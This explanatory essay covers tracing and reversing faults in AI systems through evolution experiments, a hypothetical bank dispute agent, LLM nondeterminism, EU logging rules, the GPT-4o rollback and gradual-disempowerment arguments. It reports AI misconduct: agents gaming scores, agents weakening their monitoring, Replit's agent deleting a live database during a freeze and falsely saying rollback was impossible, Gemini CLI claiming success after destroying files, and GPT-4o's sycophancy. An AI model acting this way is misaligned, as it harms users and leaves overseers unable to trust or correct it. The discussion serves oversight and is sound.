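Frozen samples are taken 500 generations apart, but with programs, researchers can record every birth. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes populations of small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations on strings of ones and zeros. The operation that earned the most, EQU, marks every position where two strings match. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and no single mutation to the ancestor could have produced even the simplest rewarded operation.

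In the population studied most closely, the line of descent from the ancestor to the final winner contained 344 steps at which a program differed from its parent. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 improved fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful.

One of the harmful mutations came immediately before EQU appeared. It disabled a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that version of the code. The next mutation, which produced EQU, might have made up for the damage without depending on it. To test this, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. A record that kept only common or successful versions would have omitted it.

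EQU evolved in 23 of 50 such populations, after 51 to 721 steps, and none of the simpler operations was essential in all 23. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports a similar pattern across many replay experiments. Separate populations tend to resemble each other more in overall fitness than in the genetic changes behind it. Two banks could likewise reach the same refusal rate by different routes, and the history of one bank's rate would not explain the other's.

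### Fossils and files

Fossils preserve a few bodies and almost never their genes, and nobody can bring the organisms back to life. Gaps in the fossil record can distort even simple counts. Blount describes a survey by the biologist Geerat Vermeij of 78 major evolutionary innovations, of which 23 seem to have evolved only once. Those 23 tend to be the oldest, so they may really be unique, or other lineages with the same innovation may have died out and left no trace.

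An office's files are better in one respect, because they often record the reasons for a decision. In the benefits office that rejects claims for missing paperwork, an investigator could find the dated memo that introduced the rule, with the manager's justification. But the memo may omit the real reason, and much of what happened was probably conversation that nobody recorded. The investigator also cannot put last year's staff back to work under the old rule to see how many claims they would have approved.

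An AI tool ecosystem can in principle have both a complete lineage, like the self-copying programs, and ancestors that still run, like the bacteria. Operators get both only if they save what each requires at the time.

### What a lineage record must contain

A lineage record is a log of which version came from which, what changed, and how each version scored. To rerun old versions, the bank has to keep more than its prompts.

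| What to keep | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, or the exact version name if a supplier runs the model | Separate a change in the model from a change in the prompt |
| Code around the model, including the router | Run the old system as a whole |
| Prompts, each with its parent | Find the line that changed |
| Versions of the tools, and what they returned | Check whether an agent went wrong or received bad data |
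| Inputs, such as customers' messages and account records | Give two versions the same cases |
| Random seeds | Repeat the same random choices |
| Scores on every test case | Find losses that a rising average hides |
| The reason for keeping or dropping each version | See what selection rewarded in practice |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, so the same seed produces the same sequence of choices. The recorded reason for keeping a version should include the rule the software actually applied, such as a score above a threshold, as well as any explanation the tuner wrote.

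Operators who save a system's versions but not its inputs, which take up more space, may be unable to work out later why something went wrong. This happened in a later episode of Lenski's experiment. Bacteria that could not use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, suspected that the citrate users had finally outcompeted them. But when the researchers restarted the population from frozen samples, the lineage survived in every replay. They inferred that some unusual disturbance in the flask had killed it. The disturbance remains unknown because the frozen samples preserved the bacteria but not the conditions in the flask that day.

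### Tracing a rise in refusals

Suppose an audit finds that a bank's agent for disputed card payments refuses twice as many claims as it did a week ago. Its prompt has gone through 84 versions in that week, each derived from the one before. The bank also has 400 old disputes that experienced staff have re-examined. A language model plays the customers and can produce only the documents that the real customer in each dispute had.

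Staff first look for the version in which the change began. They run the version from the middle of the week on all 400 disputes. If it already refuses too many, they search the earlier versions next, and otherwise the later ones. Because each test halves the range, they need at most seven. This method assumes that the behaviour stays once it has appeared. Changes in evolution sometimes reverse, as when the self-copying programs lost an operation at step 110 but had it back by step 306. Staff should therefore also test a few versions from other days.

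Staff then compare the first bad version with its parent. Suppose the two differ only in the evening-deadline line, and the parent refuses 40 of the 400 claims while the new version refuses 80. If deleting the line brings refusals back to about 40, the line is a cause of the increase. Lenski and colleagues performed the same test on EQU.

The bank can learn more by doing what Leon and colleagues did and putting the line into older versions. Suppose the line adds about four refusals to any version from Monday or Tuesday, and 40 to any version from Wednesday onwards. A change on Wednesday must have made it harmful. Staff compare the prompts from before and after that change and find that the tuner had deleted an instruction to look for the transaction number in the bank's own records before asking the customer. While that instruction was there, few customers were asked for the number, so few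 missed the deadline.

The deletion had no effect on refusals when the tuner made it, so no alarm on refusals could have caught it. Staff who removed only the deadline would leave the agent vulnerable to the next line that penalises customers for missing information. The bank's rule allowed both changes to stay because the deletion left the score unchanged and the deadline raised it.

The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine holds each agent's code and place in the family tree, and its tests produce logs of what the agent did. Zhang and colleagues went back through such records and found versions that had improved a score without doing the task it was meant to measure. These versions looked successful by score alone, but a reader who also had the code changes could see how they had earned it. This kind of audit is easy to direct because an investigator can start with the steps at which a score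 jumped.

The archive is also incomplete, because it keeps only agents that run and can still edit code. This matters little for building better agents, but anyone investigating what the system has tried would need records of the failed agents too.

### Identical requests, different answers

An AI system can be hard to replay exactly, even though it is digital. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers sent it the same request, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times. They had set the model to always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so there were no random choices for a seed to control. The model still gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

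All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

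In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register next to such a huge number, so the computer loses it. A language model performs a vast number of additions for each token. To save time, the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The reply a customer gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

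Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depends on batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A bank might accept that delay for investigations but not for live customers. Its replays would then use slightly different arithmetic from the conversations it wants to explain. If a supplier runs the model, the bank may not be able to choose which version of the calculations to use.

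How much this matters depends on the purpose of the replay. Blount and colleagues distinguish two purposes that biologists have often confused: restarting from the same point to see whether the same outcome returns, and changing something early on to see whether the outcome depends on it. Neither requires a perfect copy of the original run, but both require many runs, so the citrate researchers used thousands of cultures.

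An exact replay would be misleading for the first purpose, because it would return the same outcome every time, however unlikely that outcome had been. The bank's test of the deadline serves the second purpose. With 400 disputes, chance alone would make the difference between two versions' refusals vary by about ten (one standard deviation). A gap of four could therefore easily be luck, but a gap of 40 is convincing evidence that the versions behave differently.

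Exact repetition matters more when the bank has to establish what happened in one case, such as when a customer sues. The safest course is to store the full output when it is produced, along with everything the tools returned, so that no replay is needed.

Replays have another problem, which better arithmetic does not solve. A recorded conversation contains only the customer's answers to the old version's questions, so if the new version asks something else, the recording has no reply. The bank's simulated customers supply the missing replies, but they may be more patient than real ones, or quicker to find a receipt. The bank should check at least the main result on a small number of live disputes.

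### When a complete record is not enough

The line about the evening deadline is easy to find because it is a sentence. But if the bank retrains a model, as Airbnb does with its support models, the new version may differ from the old one by billions of slightly altered numbers. A log can list every change, but the bank can't tell from that list why the model now refuses more claims. To investigate, it can compare how the two versions behave, or retrain with part of the data left out to see which examples mattered.

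Disabling a system's parts one at a time can also miss parts that matter. Lenski and colleagues did this with the instructions in each successful program to find out which ones EQU needed. One program appeared to need only 17, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program written by hand. The test had missed some instructions because the program was partly redundant, and when one instruction was disabled, another could do its work. A model with billions of weights has far more room for this kind of redundancy.

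Often no single organisation holds the whole record. The bank has its prompts and conversations, the model's developer has the weights, and the tool makers have their code and update history. If refusals rise on the day a supplier replaces its model without notice, the bank may mistakenly look for the cause in its prompts. In the Medicare break-in, OpenAI had the logs of what its agent did and the Australian government ran the portal, but nearly three months passed before they exchanged information. Contracts could require suppliers to announce every change and keep old versions available for tests. Suppliers have reasons to resist, since old models cost money to maintain and logs can reveal trade secrets.

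Even one company can struggle to review all its transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need 83 hours to read one day's 1,000 disputes at the bank. A random sample of about 60 transcripts will usually include a fault that affects one dispute in 20, but finding a fault that affects one in 1,000 as reliably takes a sample of about 3,000. AI reviewers can read everything, but they may miss the same faults as the agents they review.

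Agents may also tamper with the evidence. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to keep them safe. The bank should therefore send its logs to a separate system where agents can add entries but not change or delete them. This protects entries that have reached the log, but does not help if an agent acts through a channel that nobody records.

### Logging duties in the European Union

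European law will require some of these records. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, whose uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
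- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must also monitor how it operates.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, according to the law firm Cooley. For the listed uses, they now start on December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this postponement covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the leasing industry group Leaseurope.

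The duties would probably not apply to the bank's agent, because the list covers decisions about a person's creditworthiness but not disputes over card payments. If the bank used a similar system to assess loans, it would have to keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Even then, the law would preserve only part of a lineage record. Article 12 covers events, such as what the system did and when, and its general rule does not mention prompts, seeds or the reasons for keeping a version. Providers must separately keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes, but nobody can run an old version from a description of it. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that each company controls, so the history may remain split between companies.

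Six months of logs, the legal minimum, is enough to investigate a sudden fault but too short for one with a long history. At one cycle every two hours, six months covers about 2,200 cycles, and OpenAI found its agent's break-in after 54 days. But if the tuner had deleted the instruction to check the bank's own records, then added the deadline eight months later, a bank that kept only six months of logs would find the deadline but not the deletion that had made it harmful.

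## Can a faulty system be rolled back or redesigned?

A bank with complete records can find both the evening-deadline line and the deletion that made it harmful. It then has to undo the damage. The bank can restore the old prompt in minutes because it is a file, but restoring it does not reopen the disputes that the agent has closed or stop the tuner from writing the same line again.

### Four kinds of reversal

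By "rollback", engineers usually mean restoring a component or its data. A full repair may also require the bank to make up for effects outside its own computers and to change the selection criterion that favoured the fault.

| Kind of reversal | What the bank does | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a component | Puts last month's prompt back | The supplier has retired the model that the prompt ran on |
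| Restoring data | Corrects the records of wrongly closed disputes | There is no backup, or using it would erase genuine changes |
| Compensating for outside effects | Reopens claims, pays refunds and apologises | Customers have already missed a rent payment |
| Changing the selection criterion | Stops scoring prompts by how many disputes close within a day | Managers like fast closures, or every better measure is slow |

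Suppose the bank restores the old prompt but leaves the tuner and its score unchanged. The tuner writes a revision every two hours, and one revision in 50 contains some form of evening deadline, so the line returns after about four days on average. If the version with the line spreads as it did before, it handles 38 percent of disputes a week later, about eleven days after the rollback. Chance might remove the line once or twice, but the tuner would write it again.

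Changing the criterion without restoring the prompt would reduce the harm only slowly. Suppose staff now judge whether a sample of disputes ended fairly, and the deadline becomes a 5 percent disadvantage. Selection needs 84 cycles to reduce the version's share of disputes from 38 percent back to 1 percent. If staff need a day to judge each sample, that takes twelve weeks, during which the agent continues to refuse honest claims. The bank should do both, because restoring the old prompt stops most of the harm today and changing the criterion keeps it from coming back.

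### GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had to restore a component and rethink a criterion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal,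 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns and OpenAI overruled it because the A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

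In both accounts, training had rewarded the model for users' approval, and the final check, an A/B test, measured the same approval. The test was therefore unlikely to catch a fault that rewarding approval had produced.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

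However, the restored version may also have been faulty. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March. OpenAI's leaders were then receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those conversations took place before the April update, so some of the problem probably predated it.

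OpenAI also changed its criteria. It promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions first. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would need substantial changes to how developers build and train models. The release tests are easier to enforce than the promise about satisfaction, which, like the bank's retention figures, is slow to measure. Satisfaction may also be the wrong target, because a person can be happy for years with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

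### Users who want the old version back

OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o in a day but found removing the model much harder. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to bring the model back. By August 12 it was back in the standard menu for all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

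*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work, 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it, and 6 percent described both. One user treated the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Many people also objected to having no choice, and Lai found that this complaint was associated with demands framed as rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users, but they show that a small group can be enough to reverse a removal.

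The protest delayed the removal by about six months. During that time, OpenAI limited the model's use less visibly. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that by late September 2025 ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI finally retired the model on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. By then, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That could still be several hundred thousand people, and the figure excludes free users who would have liked to choose it.

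A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) considers this kind of attachment a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, even without intending to. If users defend the models they feel close to, those models stay in service longer, and selection favours warmth. Something similar happened with GPT-4o's successors, as OpenAI says the complaints directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But warmth is not the same as flattery, and some protesters were complaining, as any customer might, that a work tool had disappeared overnight.

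Some users were dissatisfied with the successors. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described their attempts to recreate the model as its retirement date approached. The campaign to save the model was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By then, one supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without the training data or methods, so that the company would no longer have to run it.

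The bank may also come to depend on its agent because it no longer employs anyone who could do the work. At 20 minutes per dispute, 1,000 disputes a day would occupy about 42 clerks. If the bank has let those clerks go, it cannot simply switch the agent off, even with clear evidence that the agent is faulty. It could keep an older, simpler agent ready to take over, provided it tests that agent often enough to know that it still works.

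### A backup and an agent's report about it

Restoring data requires a copy and someone who knows it exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

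The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that covers database changes. The agent may have said a rollback was impossible without checking whether Replit had stored a backup. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's report if he had known this.

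The opposite error, falsely reporting that a backup exists, would be worse because it encourages people to take risks. An agent can also go wrong without noticing that anything needs restoring. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then found the old folder empty and reported success. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never been created.

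Vanlightly concludes that recovery should not depend on the agent that caused the damage, since the same mistaken picture of the system will mislead it again. Operators can log each action before it happens, keep old versions of data unchanged, and store backups where the agent can read but not alter them. Replit responded with similar barriers. It separated the databases that developers experiment on from live ones, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The bank should also practise restoring its data. Each month, a simple program could load a backup onto a spare machine and compare it with the original, which would test the restoration without relying on a language model.

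Restoring even a good backup may erase valid changes along with the faulty ones. Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen point. If the bank discovered a fault at 4 p.m. and restored its records from midnight, it would lose about two thirds of that day's disputes, including those the agent had handled correctly. To avoid this, the bank needs a log of individual changes so that it can restore the midnight copy and then reapply the correct ones.

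### Messages, payments and published weights

Restoring a backup cannot undo what a system has already done outside the bank's own computers. As Vanlightly notes, nobody can make the wrong person unread an email. A mistaken payment is easier to repair, because the bank can ask for the money back or send more. But the repair is a second payment that does not erase the first, and the recipient may have spent the money. Knight Capital's staff could switch off the faulty router in 2012, but the firm still owned the shares the router had bought.

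The bank can keep some effects reversible for longer by delaying them. If it holds every closing letter for a day, it can withdraw any it finds to be wrong in that time. This helps with obvious errors, such as a letter to the wrong customer. A one-day hold would not catch the evening deadline, because even comparing refusals by version took about three days to reveal that fault. A hold long enough to catch such faults would also make honest customers wait, so the bank might apply it only to refusals.

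Published model weights are an extreme case, because copying is exact and costs almost nothing. OpenAI could reverse the April update to GPT-4o because every copy ran on computers it controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and deleting the original does not affect those copies. The developer can publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but it cannot make them switch or count the copies. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o rollback that nobody could have rolled back an open model.

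Published weights solve the #Keep4o campaigners' problem, since no supplier can take the model away from its users. They would also help an investigator rerun an old version years later. A developer that publishes weights therefore guarantees that people can restore the component, but gives up the power to withdraw it.

### Redesigning instead of restoring

A rollback helps only if an earlier version was sound. If the design was bad from the start, the bank has to design a new system from scratch, which evolution cannot do. A giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and returns to the throat, a detour of several metres. In the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, the same route was short. As necks grew longer, each generation inherited the loop and stretched it a little. Moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have required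 a large change all at once, and every animal in the lineage had to survive.

Organisations can plan a large change, but they find it hard to carry out. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argue that selection makes them rigid. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Stable routines provide both, but they also resist change. Hannan and Freeman argue that an organisation's core features can change, but tend to do so more slowly than the world around it. An organisation that replaces its mission, chain of command or main technology becomes less reliable for a while and, like a new organisation, is more likely to fail.

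Large programs used to have a similar problem. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one that no longer does. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite them, with no time for other improvements.

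In May 2026, Sumner translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days with AI agents running on Claude, at a cost of about $165,000. He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate each Zig pattern, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others saw only the result and looked for reasons it was wrong. When the agents finished the first translation, none of it worked. An animal would die if its body stopped working partway through a redesign, but Bun's users noticed nothing because the old version kept running while the agents repaired the new one.

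Sumner mostly corrected the process instead of the code. When the agents began to defend clumsy workarounds with long comments, he told the reviewing agents, in one sentence, to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The habit stopped within hours. Of the four kinds of reversal, this was a change to the selection criterion.

The rewrite depended on Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks per run. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions, and the new one had to pass all of them before Sumner merged it. It still introduced 19 known faults, most of them from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, a line of Zig checked a result and also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program to save time, so the file was never added. Sumner says his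 team has fixed all 19 faults and that the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he had reasons to present the project well, but he lists the failures in unusual detail.

Hannan and Freeman's account therefore fits software less well than it used to. But Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture and behaviour the same and changed the programming language. The bank needs a system that behaves differently, and it doesn't have a million checks that define a fair decision. Its 400 re-examined disputes are a start, but writing the rest would take far longer than 11 days because people would have to agree on the right answers.

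### Changing one part without disturbing the rest

Whether the bank can redesign its system piece by piece depends on how strongly the pieces affect one another. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon illustrated the favourable case with a building that has thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If someone warms one cubicle, the rest of that room soon warms, while the room next door changes slowly and only in response to the first room's average temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. An engineer can rearrange one room without worrying much about the others.

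Dividing a system into groups of components that interact only as wholes greatly reduces the work of checking a change. A system of 40 components has 780 pairs that might affect each other. If the components form eight such groups of five, there are 80 pairs of components within groups and 28 pairs of groups, or 108 pairs in all.

Machine learning tends to weaken the separation between parts of a system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one of a model's inputs changes, retraining may alter the weight it gives to all the others. Engineers sometimes train a second model to correct the errors of a first, and improving the first can then make the two perform worse together. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners, whose fixes to the model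 can then break those teams' systems.

The paper predates agents built on language models, which seem easier to separate because they exchange ordinary text, so an operator can replace one and the others will still understand its messages. But tuning creates dependencies that are not visible in the messages. Suppose the bank installs a fairer agent for disputed payments and changes nothing else. The awkward cases that the router has learned to send there now take longer, so the router's score falls. After more tuning, the router sends those cases to the agent for general enquiries, which cannot issue refunds. Customers are then refused again, this time because of a component that nobody had suspected. To look for such dependencies, the bank can replace one component in a test system and measure how much the others' behaviour changes on the same disputes.

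Hidden dependencies complicate rollbacks too. Suppose the bank's model, prompt and search tool have each gone through ten versions, changing one at a time. The bank has run 28 of the 1,000 possible combinations. If it restores an old prompt but keeps today's model and tool, it will probably get a combination it has never run. To get a tested one, it may have to restore all three, and the supplier can make that impossible by withdrawing the old model. OpenAI will shut down the last fixed versions of GPT-4o for developers on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice, and any versions customers have fine-tuned from them will stop working at the same time. Wu adds that OpenAI never offered developers a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, so nobody outside the company can go back to it.

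### Who has the authority?

Sumner could merge a new version of Bun by pressing a button, and OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone in a day, because each controlled the whole system they wanted to change. Often no one has that control over an AI tool ecosystem. Control is divided, as the records are, and the model and tools that the bank uses may also serve hundreds of other customers.

The internet has been in both situations. On January 1, 1983, the computers on ARPANET, its forerunner, had to switch to a new set of communication rules. The US Defense Department paid for the network and could cut off anyone who refused, so the change was largely complete within months. By 1998, when engineers published the main specification of a later replacement, IPv6, no one had that power. A network that switched early gained little until others had switched too, and much of the internet still runs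 on the old rules.

Contracts can restore some authority, for example by requiring suppliers to help with a joint rollback, but a single customer may have little bargaining power. A registry's owner can remove a tool for every agent that finds it there, so registries are one of the few places where one decision affects many users. A regulator can order all banks to change their criterion at the same time.

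All of these powers have gaps. Suppose a popular tool for reading receipts reads foreign dates one day late, and agents at 50 banks have adapted by subtracting a day. If the tool's maker corrects the error, all 50 agents will get those dates wrong by a day. The maker is entitled to fix its own product but has no authority over the banks' prompts. To coordinate the change, someone would first need to know which agents had adapted, and even the banks may not know that.

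## Why do some theorists expect stronger emergent agency and others easier correction?

The banks and the maker of the receipt tool can each change their own part of a shared system, but nobody can change all of it. Some theorists expect people to lose control of AI in roughly this way, even though no single machine takes control. Others expect a system of many separate parts to be easier to inspect and repair than one powerful machine. Both sides accept that AI is fast, that software can be copied exactly and that models can reason, but they disagree about who will be able to use these properties.

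### Competition that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies buy software that can manage staff and make business decisions, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

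In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, whereas in the first version the companies stopped using banks. A fourth starts with automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency, and events move much faster. All four versions end the same way. Critch calls their common element a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up, and it hardly matters who is walking in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one member away.

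Critch's argument can be set out like this:

1. A company that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for people.
2. Competition makes the slower companies automate or shrink, whichever jobs go first.
3. No government or agreement among companies changes this in time.
4. Therefore people lose control of production, even if no person or machine planned it.

The versions of the story illustrate what "robust" means, but they are not evidence that real competition is robust, since one author wrote all the endings. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones give in or lose importance.

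In the discussion that followed, a critic asked how the owners could lose out if each company's AI served its shareholders, since such a company would produce as much as it could and then hand over the proceeds. Critch replied with the example of an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells it to carry on without them, and it then makes more decisions that the board would rather have avoided. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal.

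Critch also treats alignment, meaning how well a system does what people want, as a matter of degree, and warns against rounding a number close to 1 up to exactly 1. If each unsupervised decision preserves 99.99 percent of the fit between the company's conduct and the board's wishes, and the losses multiply, the fit after 10,000 decisions is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. A meeting that restores the fit after every 100 decisions keeps it above 99 percent. This model is crude, because real errors can cancel out, but it suggests that a company whose AI decides a hundred times faster needs meetings a hundred times as often, and the boards in the story give up such frequent meetings.

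### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from companies to culture and government. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. The second reason is easier to overlook because it has always been there. About 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. A government that lives on taxes from its workers has more reason to educate them and listen to them than one that lives on oil revenue.

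In outline, the argument is:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought.
2. AI can take over much of that work, because its owners can copy and retrain it cheaply.
3. As the dependence weakens, people lose their means of steering these systems, and AI follows any harmful incentives more effectively than people did.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
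5. Therefore humanity may lose nearly all its influence, and perhaps the means to live, even if no AI seeks power.

The fourth premise is meant to rule out an obvious remedy if AI takes people's jobs, which is for the state to tax AI's profits and pay everybody an income. People would then depend on the state for their income at a time when the state no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small real example from culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting, although nobody set out to copy the character. The behaviour has done little harm, and companies now usually adjust their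 models to suppress it, so the example is better evidence of inheritance between AI systems than of a loss of human control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappear, the people who own the machines still receive income. There are few leading countries and AI companies, so their leaders could agree to stop a ruinous race, and truthful AI advisers could warn them about it. The convincing versions of the disempowerment argument therefore either require AI that works against its owners or end with a few people holding most of the power. The essay estimates that everyone losing influence despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

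Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power without having real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend it. He expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed. The violence settled who ruled, and later kings, who knew about it, gradually gave up their remaining power. The example shows that a nominal owner can lose control, but it doesn't show that this happens without violence.

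Other replies question the assumptions behind such scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while it still needed human help with many tasks, that dependence would continue to protect people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the framework assumes present institutions are aligned enough to correct themselves. If these institutions serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, remedies that rely on them will also be weaker.

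### Bounded tasks and opposing roles

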